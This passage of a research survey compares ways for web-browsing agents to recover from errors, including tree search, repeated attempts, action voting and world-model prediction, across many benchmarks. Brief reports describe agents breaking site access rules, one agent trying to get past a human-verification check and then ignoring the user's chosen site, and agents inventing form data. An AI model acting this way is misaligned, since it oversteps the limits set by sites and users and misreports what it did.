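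These rates come mostly from low-stakes tests. *PrecogUI* (2026), an agent for graphical interfaces, resumed successfully in 69.7% to 73.1% of episodes after navigating back or restoring a checkpoint, but its tests excluded making purchases and sending messages. The rates are therefore least informative about the steps in a real shopping task where going back matters most.

### Dead ends that going back cannot solve

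Sometimes the agent has made no mistake, but the page it needs is unavailable. Going back and clicking the same link again will lead to the same obstacle. *AgentHeal* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of lasting barrier, including deleted pages, login screens, CAPTCHAs, paywalls, regional restrictions and servers that stay down.

The right response depends on what else is available. If a journal article is behind a paywall, the agent may find the same version in a university's archive. If it finds only an earlier draft, it can use that but should tell the user the figures may have changed. When only the user can open the page, for example by logging in, the agent should ask. If there is no legitimate source, it should stop and explain why.

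Liu and colleagues built 225 requests in a simulated web and tested each in three versions: the page was available, it was blocked but a legitimate alternative existed, or it was blocked and the agent could find at most misleading look-alikes. An agent that always answered or always gave up would fail many of these tasks. Thirteen models completed an average of 89.4% of the tasks without a barrier and 43.7% of those with one. On 180 barriers recorded from real websites, the average was 63.4%. Agents also had to describe their source or the barrier correctly and obey the site's access rules, so some failures reflect poor reporting or rule-breaking rather than an inability to find another route.

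Many agents did not recognise when to stop. Tasks without a barrier usually took three to five steps. On tasks that had no solution, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash averaged more than 37 steps, many of them useless retries and searches, while GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5 averaged fewer than ten.

An agent that stops early may still fail to find a way around an obstacle. In the simulated web, Claude Haiku 5.5 responded correctly to 88.0% of the unsolvable tasks but found a legitimate source in only 27.6% of the solvable ones. MiniMax-3.1-Flash found one in 42.7% of the solvable tasks, but it handled only 19.1% of the unsolvable ones correctly and broke access rules in 28.7% of its runs.

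Liu and colleagues improved DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's results without any rollback or search by adding the access rules and a checklist for the final report to its prompt. Its success on blocked tasks rose from 57.8% to 70.7%. It found a legitimate alternative in 62.7% of the solvable tasks, up from 52.0%, so the prompt improved how it looked for other sources as well as its reporting.

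## Does trying several paths do better than following one?

Tree search keeps a list of alternatives, so an agent can leave its current path for a page that looks more promising. A linear agent keeps no such list, so when it backs out of a dead end, it has no record of better options to try.

### Best-first search on the kettle task

Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, built what they describe as the first tree search to improve language-model agents on realistic websites. Their algorithm keeps a list of pages it has reached but not yet examined, called the frontier, and repeats four operations:

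1. Take the page with the highest priority from the frontier.
2. Score how close it is to completing the task.
3. Stop if the score reaches a threshold or the budget of pages runs out, and return to the best page found.
4. Otherwise, ask the model for several possible actions, carry out each one, and add the resulting pages to the frontier with the current page's score as their priority. Then start again.

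To score a page, a model that can read images looks at the goal and the screenshots so far. It judges whether the task is complete (1), on track (0.5) or failing (0). It does this 20 times, and the score is the average:

$$v = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{j=1}^{20} u_j, \qquad u_j \in \{0,\ 0.5,\ 1\}$$

Suppose the agent shopping for a kettle has set the maximum price and now searches up to six pages, considering at most two proposals on each. The scores below are invented.

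| Page examined | Score | What the search does next |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Results under $40 | 0.5 | Ticks each delivery box in turn and stores both lists at 0.5 |
| 2. List with "Pickup by Friday" ticked | 0.6 | Opens two kettles and stores their pages at 0.6 |
| 3. First kettle, arriving Tuesday | 0.1 | Stores the pages it leads to at 0.1 |
| 4. Second kettle, arriving Tuesday | 0.1 | Goes back, because the other list, at 0.5, is now the best page left |
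| 5. List with "Delivery by Friday" ticked | 0.7 | Opens the $34 kettle and stores its page at 0.7 |
| 6. The $34 kettle, arriving Thursday | 0.8 | Stops at its budget and continues from here |

The search recovers from the wrong box without identifying it as the mistake, as long as the product pages score lower than the stored alternative. But if the scorer failed to account for "Tuesday" and gave the first kettle 0.9, the search would settle on the wrong product. The search also must not buy a kettle while exploring.

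### With and without search

Koh and colleagues compared the same models with and without search on WebArena and on VisualWebArena, a related set of 910 tasks that require understanding images. Every agent in the table could take at most five actions, but the search agents could examine up to 20 pages before each action.

| Benchmark | Model | Success without search | Success with search |
|---|---|---|---|
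| VisualWebArena | GPT-4o | 18.9% | 26.4% |
| VisualWebArena | Llama-3-70B | 7.6% | 16.7% |
| WebArena | GPT-4o | 15.0% | 19.2% |
| WebArena | Llama-3-70B | 7.6% | 10.1% |

These models are now old, but the comparison isolates the effect of search well. Allowing more steps without search helped much less, with GPT-4o completing 19.8% of VisualWebArena tasks at a limit of 30 steps. In one task, the agent had to add two types of canned fruit from the same brand to a comparison list. Without search, it added the first, returned to the home page and got lost. With search, it abandoned unproductive branches and found both.

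The gain from search depended heavily on the scorer. On a subset of 200 tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 24.5% of the time without search, 28.5% with search and one judgement per page, and 37.0% with search and 20 judgements per page. When Koh and colleagues used the benchmark's own success check as the scorer, the rate rose to 43.5%. More than half the tasks still failed, so better scoring alone would not have solved them. A search can choose only among the actions the model proposes, and this one could look only five steps ahead.

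Search also uses more computation, which might improve results even without search. Koh and colleagues tested this by letting the agent make several complete attempts and choosing one with the same scorer. The success rate levelled off at about 30% with seven attempts. A search limited to five pages per step, which used about as much computation as five attempts, reached 32.0%. Most of the gain from a small search could have come from extra computation and a good selector, and a two-point difference is only four tasks. The evidence for search is stronger when more computation is allowed, because the larger search reached 37.0% while further independent attempts no longer helped much.

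That larger budget could require up to 20 times as many model calls as running the agent without search. Each return to an earlier page also meant resetting the test site and replaying the actions that led there. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) criticizes search methods more broadly, including Language Agent Tree Search (LATS, 2023), for pursuing accuracy as if computation were unlimited. These methods generally can't adjust the search as the budget runs down.

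### How far ahead does the agent need to look?

*Branch-and-Browse* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent designed to make tree search more efficient. The agent divides the task into subtasks and scores pages by progress on the current subtask. It records the actions it has tried on each page, and all branches share these records. It also evaluates unexplored links in the background, which saved more time than its faster method of returning to earlier pages.

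On WebArena with GPT-4o, the agent completed 35.8% of tasks, compared with 19.2% for Koh and colleagues' search agent. With branching turned off, the agent completed 23.9%, while Koh and colleagues' baseline agent completed 15.0%, so more than half of the difference existed without search.

Both studies varied how many actions the agent tried on each page and how many steps ahead it looked. Koh and colleagues used their 200 VisualWebArena tasks, and He, Cui and colleagues used WebArena.

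| Steps ahead | Actions tried per page | Koh and colleagues, success | He, Cui and colleagues, success | He, Cui and colleagues, time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 1 | 24.5% | 23.9% | 8.2 min |
| 1 | 3 | 26.0% | 25.3% | 8.7 min |
| 1 | 5 | 32.0% | 31.5% | 10.9 min |
| 2 | 5 | 35.0% | 33.7% | 11.6 min |
| 3 | 5 | 35.5% | 34.4% | 11.9 min |
| 5 | 5 | 37.0% | 35.8% | 12.4 min |

In both studies, trying five actions and looking one step ahead gave at least 60% of the full gain. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from comparing the immediate results of several actions, with less coming from escaping dead ends many steps deep.

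He, Cui and colleagues held the overall search budget constant across these settings, so their gain of 12 points is some of the better evidence for search. Their average time of 12.4 minutes, which they compare with 20.8 for the older tree search, is less informative because it covers only successful tasks. They left out failed runs because these often fell into loops and took disproportionately long, but a user would have to wait through them too.

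An agent can also do well on WebArena without tree search. AgentOccam, which gives the model a better-designed view of the page, completed 43.1% of the tasks this way. WebOperator, which uses tree search with GPT-4o, later completed 54.6%, and Dihan and colleagues attribute its lead over earlier tree-search agents to the design of its search.

### Starting again instead of going back

An agent can avoid the problem of returning to an earlier page by making several independent attempts at the whole task from the same starting point, after which a judge picks one result. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025) tested this on 361 OSWorld tasks in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*. After each attempt, a model compares the screenshots before and after every action and writes down what changed. The judge reads all these accounts together before choosing.

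With GPT-5, a single attempt succeeded 62.6% of the time, and the attempt the judge chose from ten succeeded 69.9% of the time. With GPT-5 Mini, the success rate rose from 49.8% to 60.2%. Most of that gain came from the method of judging, since a version of WebJudge that scored each of the ten attempts separately reached only 50.4%.

The results also suggest that chance explains only some of the failures. If attempts were independent and every task equally hard, an agent with a 62.6% success rate would succeed at least once in four attempts on 98% of tasks. GPT-5 did so on 74.7%. It failed all four attempts on about a quarter of the tasks, which suggests a lasting gap in its abilities or its view of the screen, or a fault in the test, none of which can be fixed by repeating the task.

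Each GPT-5 attempt cost $0.72 on average, so ten attempts cost $7.20, not including judging, for a gain of about seven points. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues divided a fixed number of steps among several attempts, a single attempt did best at small budgets because attempts that shared the budget ran out of steps before finishing. Four attempts sharing 200 steps beat a single agent by 4.25 points, though the single agent apparently had only 100 steps. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) proposes measuring this trade-off by comparing how quickly additional tokens improve the result in the current attempt and in a fresh one.

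Tang, Chen and Lan (2026), in *Agent Alpha*, compared independent attempts with a more elaborate tree search on the same benchmark. Their agent uses Monte Carlo tree search, which balances actions that have scored well against actions it has rarely tried. From state $s$, it follows the action

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \left[ Q_{\max}(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\sum_b N(s,b)}{N(s,a)+1}} \right]$$

where $Q_{\max}(s,a)$ is the best score found on any path that begins with action $a$, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has taken that action, and $c$ sets the weight on exploration. The search then adds new actions at the end of the path, scores them and updates the values along it.

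With GPT-5 Mini, this search completed 64.3% of tasks, compared with 54.3% for the best of three attempts. The paper's abstract describes the computation as equivalent, but successful tasks averaged 1,117 seconds with search and 313 with independent attempts. A fairer comparison might be with ten attempts, which reached 60.2% in Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues' tests. Search would then lead by about four points, although the two studies used different step limits.

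Design choices mattered more than this difference. When the search used the average score along a path instead of the best one, the success rate fell to 45.4%, lower than with three independent attempts. When the judge scored each new action separately instead of comparing it with its alternatives, the success rate fell to 58.0%. Tang, Chen and Lan also list errors in reconstructing earlier states among the main causes of the remaining failures.

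Both methods rely on computers that can be copied or reset. On a live shopping site, four attempts to buy a kettle could put four kettles in the same basket, or place four orders before a judge had compared the attempts.

### Asking for more suggestions at each step

An agent can also compare possible actions without trying them. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026) sampled several actions at each step and carried out only one. They used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and counted every token the model read or wrote.

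| How the agent chose each action | WebArena-Lite success | Tokens per task | Online-Mind2Web success | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took the only sample | 38.8% | 96,000 | 22.6% | 169,000 |
| Most common of 5 | 42.4% | 460,000 | 20.2% | 888,000 |
| Most common of 20 | 43.0% | 1.8 million | 15.1% | 3.6 million |
| A further model call picked from 5 | 42.8% | 442,000 | 27.4% | 960,000 |
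| The same, but only when the samples disagreed | 47.9% | 405,000 | 32.0% | 922,000 |

With about 20 times as many tokens, voting scored four points higher on one benchmark but more than seven points lower on the other. Extra computation alone therefore can't explain the gains from search. Lee and colleagues suspect that voting did worse on the longer tasks because similar actions with different wording split the vote.

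Their best method, CATTS, measures disagreement at each step. One version uses the margin

$$\Delta = p_1 - p_2$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of samples for the most and second most common actions. If three of five samples tick "Pickup by Friday" and two tick "Delivery by Friday", then $\Delta = 0.2$ and the harness asks the model to decide between them. If all five tick the pickup box, $\Delta = 1$ and the harness accepts it, so the method can't catch a mistake that the model makes consistently.

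Checking every step was worse because the extra call sometimes overruled a choice the samples largely agreed on. Runs where this happened succeeded 35.0% of the time, compared with 46.9% for other runs. The CATTS scores are somewhat inflated because Lee and colleagues report results for the threshold that worked best on each benchmark. The average success rate across all the thresholds they tried on WebArena-Lite was 45.6%.

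### Imagining the next page

On a live site, an agent may be able to predict what an action would do before taking it. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, built such an agent, WebDreamer. At each step, the model proposes several actions and discards irrelevant ones. It then describes in words how the page would change after each remaining action and scores each prediction. The agent carries out only the action with the best score, looks at the real page and repeats the process.

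The table compares WebDreamer with a linear agent and with Koh and colleagues' tree search, all using GPT-4o. The ranges for steps and time cover the three VisualWebArena sites.

| Measure | Linear agent | WebDreamer | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 233 VisualWebArena tasks | 17.6% | 23.6% | 26.2% |
| Steps per VisualWebArena task | 3.4 to 5.1 | 4.1 to 5.2 | 9.9 to 13.6 |
| Seconds per VisualWebArena task | 68 to 88 | 179 to 234 | 749 to 972 |
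| Success on 100 Online-Mind2Web tasks | 26.0% | 37.0% | Not tested |
| Success on 104 Mind2Web-Live tasks | 20.2% | 25.0% | Not tested |

WebDreamer achieved about 70% of tree search's gain on VisualWebArena in about a quarter of the time. Gu and colleagues did not run tree search on the other two benchmarks because they couldn't reset the live websites those benchmarks use.

The predictions seem to matter. When the model scored the proposed actions without first predicting their results, it did only slightly better than the linear agent. Poor predictions also helped little. When the small model Qwen2-VL-7B made them, the agent did no better than the linear agent on two of the three benchmarks. A version of the same model trained on 3.1 million recorded web interactions nearly matched GPT-4o on the live sites.

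Predicting two or three steps ahead worked less well than predicting one, though it still beat the linear agent. Gu and colleagues found that the model tended to hallucinate convenient buttons that its own predicted page did not contain, so every path began to look reasonable. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) reports a related problem in agents that can choose when to consult a simulation. These agents hesitated, analysed too much and misread the results.

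Predicting an action's result instead of trying it avoids the most risk with actions like clicking "Pay", which spends real money. But a model can't supply facts that only the site has. It can predict that ticking "Delivery by Friday" will shorten the list of kettles, but the agent has to look at the new list to find out whether the $34 kettle is on it.

### Planning the whole task first

Planning ahead is sometimes presented as another alternative to working step by step. Shahnovsky and Dror built an agent that writes a complete numbered plan from the first page and receives it again at every step. They compared it with WebArena's step-by-step agent, using GPT-4o-mini for both.

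Part of their comparison concerns repeated actions, for which they define a "repetitiveness rate":

$$\text{repetitiveness rate} = 1 - \text{average share of repeated actions per task}$$

The measure's name is misleading, because a higher rate means less repetition. The step-by-step agent scored 79% and the planner 81%, so about 21% and 19% of their actions were repeats. Planning ahead barely affected repetition. The measure counts only actions identical to the one just before, so it misses loops that alternate between different actions.

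The planner also took more steps, 20 on average compared with 15 for the step-by-step agent and 8 for people. It completed 58% of the steps in the human solutions, while the step-by-step agent completed 82%. One task was to find how long it would take to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to the airport. The plan had no step for selecting walking directions, probably because the model wrote it as if the map would show every mode of travel at once. A person would see on the page that the map was set to another mode.

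Shahnovsky and Dror report overall success rates of 38.4% for the step-by-step agent and 36.3% for the planner. These totals are hard to interpret because they also report that neither agent exceeds 13% on any individual site. A plan can help an agent keep track of its goal, but the planner still followed a single path, which it chose before seeing most of the pages.

### Can a model search inside its own reasoning?

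Reasoning models can consider several approaches in their thoughts before acting, which might make a search program unnecessary. In *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) argue that the models of early 2025 did not consider these approaches systematically. They asked models to solve puzzles and computing problems in a fixed format so a program could check each step of the reasoning.

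One error they describe is incorrect backtracking, in which the model tries to return to an earlier decision but restores a wrong or outdated state. It then skips some possibilities or examines others twice. They suggest this happens because the model writes its reasoning as a single sequence of text, without a separate record of where each branch began.

Models also revisited ideas they had already rejected. Asked to make 24 from 12, 13, 2 and 8, Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept trying 12 + 13 − 8 + 2, which equals 19, before it found 8 × (13 − 12 + 2). QwQ-32B alternated between two ideas about 90 times and used up its token budget without answering. These loops resemble those of web agents, although neither model was using a website.

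Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli use a simple model to show why such lapses may go unnoticed on easy problems. Imagine a tree of choices with $d$ levels and $m$ correct endings. If the model keeps each necessary branch with probability $q$, its chance of finding at least one correct ending is

$$P = 1 - (1 - q^{\,d-1})^m$$

With one correct ending, this formula is almost the same as the $p^N$ formula for a chain of steps. With several correct endings, the success rate stays high at first, then falls sharply as the number of levels grows. For $q = 0.95$ and five correct endings, it is above 99.9% at 5 levels, 91% at 20 and 22% at 60. A short test could therefore make an unsystematic model look reliable. However, the formula treats the paths to different endings as independent, and paths that share early choices would fail together more often.

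The examples show that these errors occur, but newer models may make fewer of them. A web agent that searches only in its thoughts must also predict pages it has not seen, and in WebDreamer those predictions became unreliable after one step. Koh and colleagues' program avoids part of the difficulty by storing the frontier, the list of untried pages, outside the model, so the model does not have to remember it.

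## How far have stronger models removed these failures while still working step by step?

Scores for agents that still work step by step have risen steeply since early 2025, so linear execution can't fully explain these failures. Two changes described in earlier sections may have helped. Thinking models resisted self-conditioning, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired a larger share of its errors than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did.

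### From 30% to over 90% on one benchmark

The table shows success rates on Online-Mind2Web's 300 tasks on live websites. The first five scores come from Xue and colleagues, and the later ones come from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, and Browser Use, a company that sells a web agent of the same name.

| Agent | Date of result | How it works | Judge | Success |
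|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | April 2025 | One action at a time | Humans | 30.7% |
| Browser Use, open-source version | April 2025 | Step by step, sometimes with several actions per step | Humans | 30.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | April 2025 | Step by step | Humans | 29.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | April 2025 | Step by step | Humans | 56.3% |
| Operator | April 2025 | One visible path, internal method unclear | Humans | 61.3% |
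| SeeAct with GPT-5 | October 2025 | One action at a time | Automatic | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Early 2026 | From screenshots, control method unclear | Unclear | 92.8% |
| Browser Use Cloud | March 2026 | Unclear | Browser Use's own AI judge | 97% |

The cleanest comparison is between the two Claude agents, which both work step by step. Anthropic released them only four months apart, yet the later one succeeds almost twice as often. The two highest scores are weaker evidence about step-by-step agents, because it is unclear whether the agents that achieved them ever try several paths.

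Other commercial agents fall in between. OpenAI reports 70.9% for the Agent Mode of its Atlas browser. Tang and colleagues list 69.0% for Google's computer-use agent and 78.7% for Yutori's Navigator. It is also unclear how these agents choose their actions. Tang and colleagues say all their scores come from the automatic judge WebJudge-7B, but their figures for Browser Use and Operator match the human verdicts, not the 24.3% and 59.0% that WebJudge-7B gave those agents.

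Differences between judges can't explain a rise from 30% to over 90%. In Xue and colleagues' tests, even the most lenient version of WebJudge overestimated an agent's success by at most 10.5 points. Small differences in score mean little, though, because reported results for the same agent vary. For ABP, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, Browser Use gives 86%, while Steel.dev's *Browser Agent Leaderboards* gives 90.5%.

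Progress is also uneven across benchmarks. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.4 completed 75.0% of tasks on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld, compared with 47.3% for GPT-5.2 and 72.4% for humans. On WebArena-Verified, GPT-5.4 scored 67.3% and GPT-5.2 scored 65.4%. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had reached 83.4% on OSWorld by September 2026. The model scored 75.7% on Dong's own benchmark, which checks more than 2,800 intermediate subgoals. Failures on that benchmark included misplaced clicks and actions irrelevant to the current subgoal.

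### How much comes from the model?

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* ran 12 models in two harnesses, SeeAct and Browser Use, which helps to separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. In SeeAct, GPT-5 scored 42.3%, o3 39.0% and Claude Sonnet 4 36.7%. In Browser Use, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 38.3%. Switching between these models in the same harness therefore made a modest difference of at most 5.6 points. Some other models did much worse. *Online Mind2Web*, from Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, lists o4-mini at 18% to 20%.

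Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 38.3% in Browser Use and 56.3% with Anthropic's computer-use tool. The judges differed, but the computer-use version still scored 47.3% under the strictest automatic judge in Xue and colleagues' study. Both versions work step by step, so a better harness can apparently raise success without giving the agent stored alternatives or a way to restore earlier states.

Xue and colleagues' observations of Operator suggest that self-checking and exploration also improved. Operator routinely rechecked the user's requirements and corrected missing or wrong filters. It also explored far more than the other agents, taking 2.6 times as many steps as a human on the tasks it completed. The others took about as many steps as a human, but they tended to commit to one approach and get stuck in dead ends. Operator's persistence also made it slow, and a difficult task could take it 44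 minutes.

### Do newer models repeat themselves less?

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues at METR (2025) read 31 failed runs by GPT-4 1106, from November 2023, and 32 by the newer o1, and assigned each failure a main cause.

| Cause of failure | GPT-4 1106 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Abandoning the task too early | 8 | 16 |
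| Incorrect reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

Repetition fell from 39% of failures to 6%, which is unlikely to be chance even in samples this small. Kwa and colleagues conclude that newer models adapt better to their mistakes. However, the tasks involved software rather than websites, and o1's failures came from harder tasks because it had solved more of the easy ones. The counts cover only failed runs, so they don't show how often either model repeated itself in successful ones. Still, they suggest that a model can largely stop repeating itself without tree search or rollback.

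Premature abandonment doubled in the same comparison. This increase is less certain, but it fits the results in DeLoop, where training against loops also made agents finish sooner.

*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a case that shows how much the model can matter within one harness. Several models had to create a poll with four possible meeting times on the scheduling site Doodle. Qwen 3.5 started clicking through the calendar week by week, switched to the month view because this would take too long, and completed the task. GPT-5.4 tried about a dozen JavaScript workarounds, then stopped without finishing. Gemini 3 Flash sent an invalid command and kept sending variants with the same fault, getting the same error in 125 of its 163 turns.

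Frontier models still sometimes repeat invalid actions, as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did in StressWeb. In *Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents*, Gaur and Lane (2026) argue that better models alone won't solve the problem. A typical agent rereads the whole page before every action, which can add 20,000 to 80,000 tokens per action. They say this buries the goal and prevents the agent from recognising a page it has already seen. They cite a study in which Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck partway through nearly half of its runs on WebArena-Lite.

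Gaur and Lane propose, but don't test, an agent that rereads the page only after a meaningful change, such as a new address or a failed action. Even if they are right, their argument concerns how the harness presents pages. The agent would still follow a single path and replan from wherever it was. Their claim that the problem is independent of the model's ability is also hard to reconcile with the Doodle runs.

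Later evidence on frontier models is more limited. In June 2026, Browser Use tested Claude Fable 5 on its own set of 100 live web tasks. The model passed 80, gave an incorrect result on 16 and reached the 30-minute limit on four. So few timeouts suggest that endless loops were rare, although some of the 16 incorrect runs could have contained loops.

### Longer tasks need longer runs

*Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 200 tasks that span several live websites, such as comparing products across shops or planning a trip to all 30 Major League Baseball stadiums. Tasks have 6.1 requirements on average, and an agent succeeds only if it meets all of them. An automatic judge checks each requirement separately, and its verdicts on whole tasks agreed with human verdicts in 92.6% of 120 sampled runs.

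With a limit of 100 steps, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 44.5% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 completed 33.5%. Opus succeeded on 97.8% of the easy tasks, 71.7% of the medium ones and 11.0% of the hard ones. Both agents worked step by step. Opus issued exactly one action per model call, while GPT-5.4 averaged 2.03 and sometimes queued actions before it had seen the next page.

The step limit accounts for much of the decline in linear agents' success on long tasks. When Jang and colleagues gave Opus 200 steps, its success rate rose to 76.5%. It gained 15 points between steps 100 and 150 and another 17 between steps 150 and 200, so it was still making progress late in its runs. On a set of 76 hard tasks, it reached 64.5%.

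Qwen3.5-9B, a weaker model, completed one of the same 76 tasks within 100 steps and had completed no others by step 200. It often switched between tabs without collecting what the task required. Both agents followed a single path with the same budget, so the difference in results comes from the model or how it uses its harness.

The successful agents also found ways around the limits of linear execution. Across its runs, Opus middle-clicked 131 times to open links in background tabs without leaving the current page. It could switch to these unexamined pages later, which gave it a crude version of the stored alternatives in tree search. When a site blocked access, Opus sometimes found an archived copy. It also searched pages for a keyword and quickly left those that did not contain it, which kept it out of some dead ends.

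In its remaining failures, Opus often kept collecting new information without moving on to the rest of the task, which looked like neither a loop nor a dead end. When asked to plan a birthday weekend in New York, it spent 140 steps comparing hotel rates across every weekend in May and found the Yankees' home games, but it never opened the individual event pages or wrote the plan. Of its 12 runs that met no requirements within 100 steps, half failed in a similar way.

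By contrast, in four of the seven runs where GPT-5.4 met no requirements, it wrote a detailed and correct plan, then stopped after a few steps. A larger budget or better backtracking would not have helped in those runs.

### Blocked pages, early stops and misread instructions

ClawBench tests 153 everyday tasks on 144 live platforms, such as placing orders, booking appointments and submitting applications. The agent uses the real site, but the harness blocks the final request. Of the eight models run in the same harness, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best at 33.3%, followed by Qwen 3.5 at 26.1%, while GPT-5.4 reached 6.5%.

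The researchers examined 26 of Sonnet 4.6's failures in detail. Some had more than one cause, so the counts add up to 29.

| What went wrong | Failures |
|---|---|
| The site blocked automated browsing | 8 |
| The agent stopped before the final submission | 7 |
| The agent got stuck at login or sign-up | 5 |
| The agent chose the wrong version of a product | 4 |
| The agent looped on a page that kept changing | 3 |
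| The agent invented information for a form | 2 |

Only three of these failures involved this kind of loop. The worst, on Airbnb, lasted 1,204 actions. The other categories may also contain some repetition, because agents retried repeatedly at barriers, but stopping the retries would not have given them access to the site. For example, GLM-5 recognised a human-verification test on the property site Zillow, tried several ways around it, then switched to another property site, although the user had asked it to apply through Zillow.

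Runs that stop early need a remedy other than backtracking. On a cosmetics site, Sonnet 4.6 put the right two products in the basket and reached the checkout, but its run ended while it was typing the street address. Every step up to that point was correct, so backtracking would only have taken it further from finishing.

*RealWebAssist* (Ye, Shi and colleagues) tests whether agents understand instructions from real users. Ten people gave a human assistant spoken instructions for tasks such as shopping and planning trips. A model then receives the recorded page and the latest instruction, and must choose where to click. The best combination, o3 with a separate model to locate the click, got 76.7% of steps right but completed only 14.0% of the 107 tasks, compared with 93.4% for the human assistant.

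Of the best system's errors, 56.7% came from misunderstanding the instruction and 43.3% from clicking the wrong place despite understanding it. In one session, the user opened two search results in new tabs and then asked to look at "the first one we just opened". The model chose the first search result instead of the first new tab.

Ye and colleagues use recorded pages, so the agent never sees the result of a wrong click and can't repair it. The 14.0% is therefore not evidence that agents can't recover. A single mistake fails the task, as in the $p^N$ model. With about 18 instructions per task and 76.7% accuracy, that model predicts less than 1% success. The actual rate is higher, probably because tasks vary in length and difficulty.

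### What changes along with the model

GPT-5.4 scored 92.8% on Online-Mind2Web, 33.5% on Odysseys and 6.5% on ClawBench. These benchmarks differ in their harnesses, budgets and judges as well as their tasks. In at least half of GPT-5.4's ClawBench runs, the browser sent no network requests, so the agent apparently never opened a website. The 6.5% score is therefore weak evidence of how well the agent would have recovered from mistakes once it got started.

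Step limits can have a large effect on success rates. In the Odysseys results, doubling the limit raised Opus 4.6's success by 32 points, more than the 27-point gain from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7 on Online-Mind2Web. Companies also change their models' training between versions, often without saying how much of it involved websites, so a gain could come from better page perception, more practice with forms or better repair of errors.

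Benchmark errors add further uncertainty. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026) audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. If that rate held elsewhere, an agent scored at 75% could have completed almost 79% of its tasks. Among the genuine failures, problems with planning and with checking results outnumbered problems with carrying out actions.

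Odysseys and ClawBench also date from April 2026, before Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6, and newer models would probably score higher. But higher scores still wouldn't show how much linear execution limits them. The search experiments in the previous section tested this by comparing the same model with and without stored alternatives, but mostly used much older models. The gains across model generations show that a linear agent can do far better than those of early 2025, but not how much better a current model would do if it could also return to earlier states.
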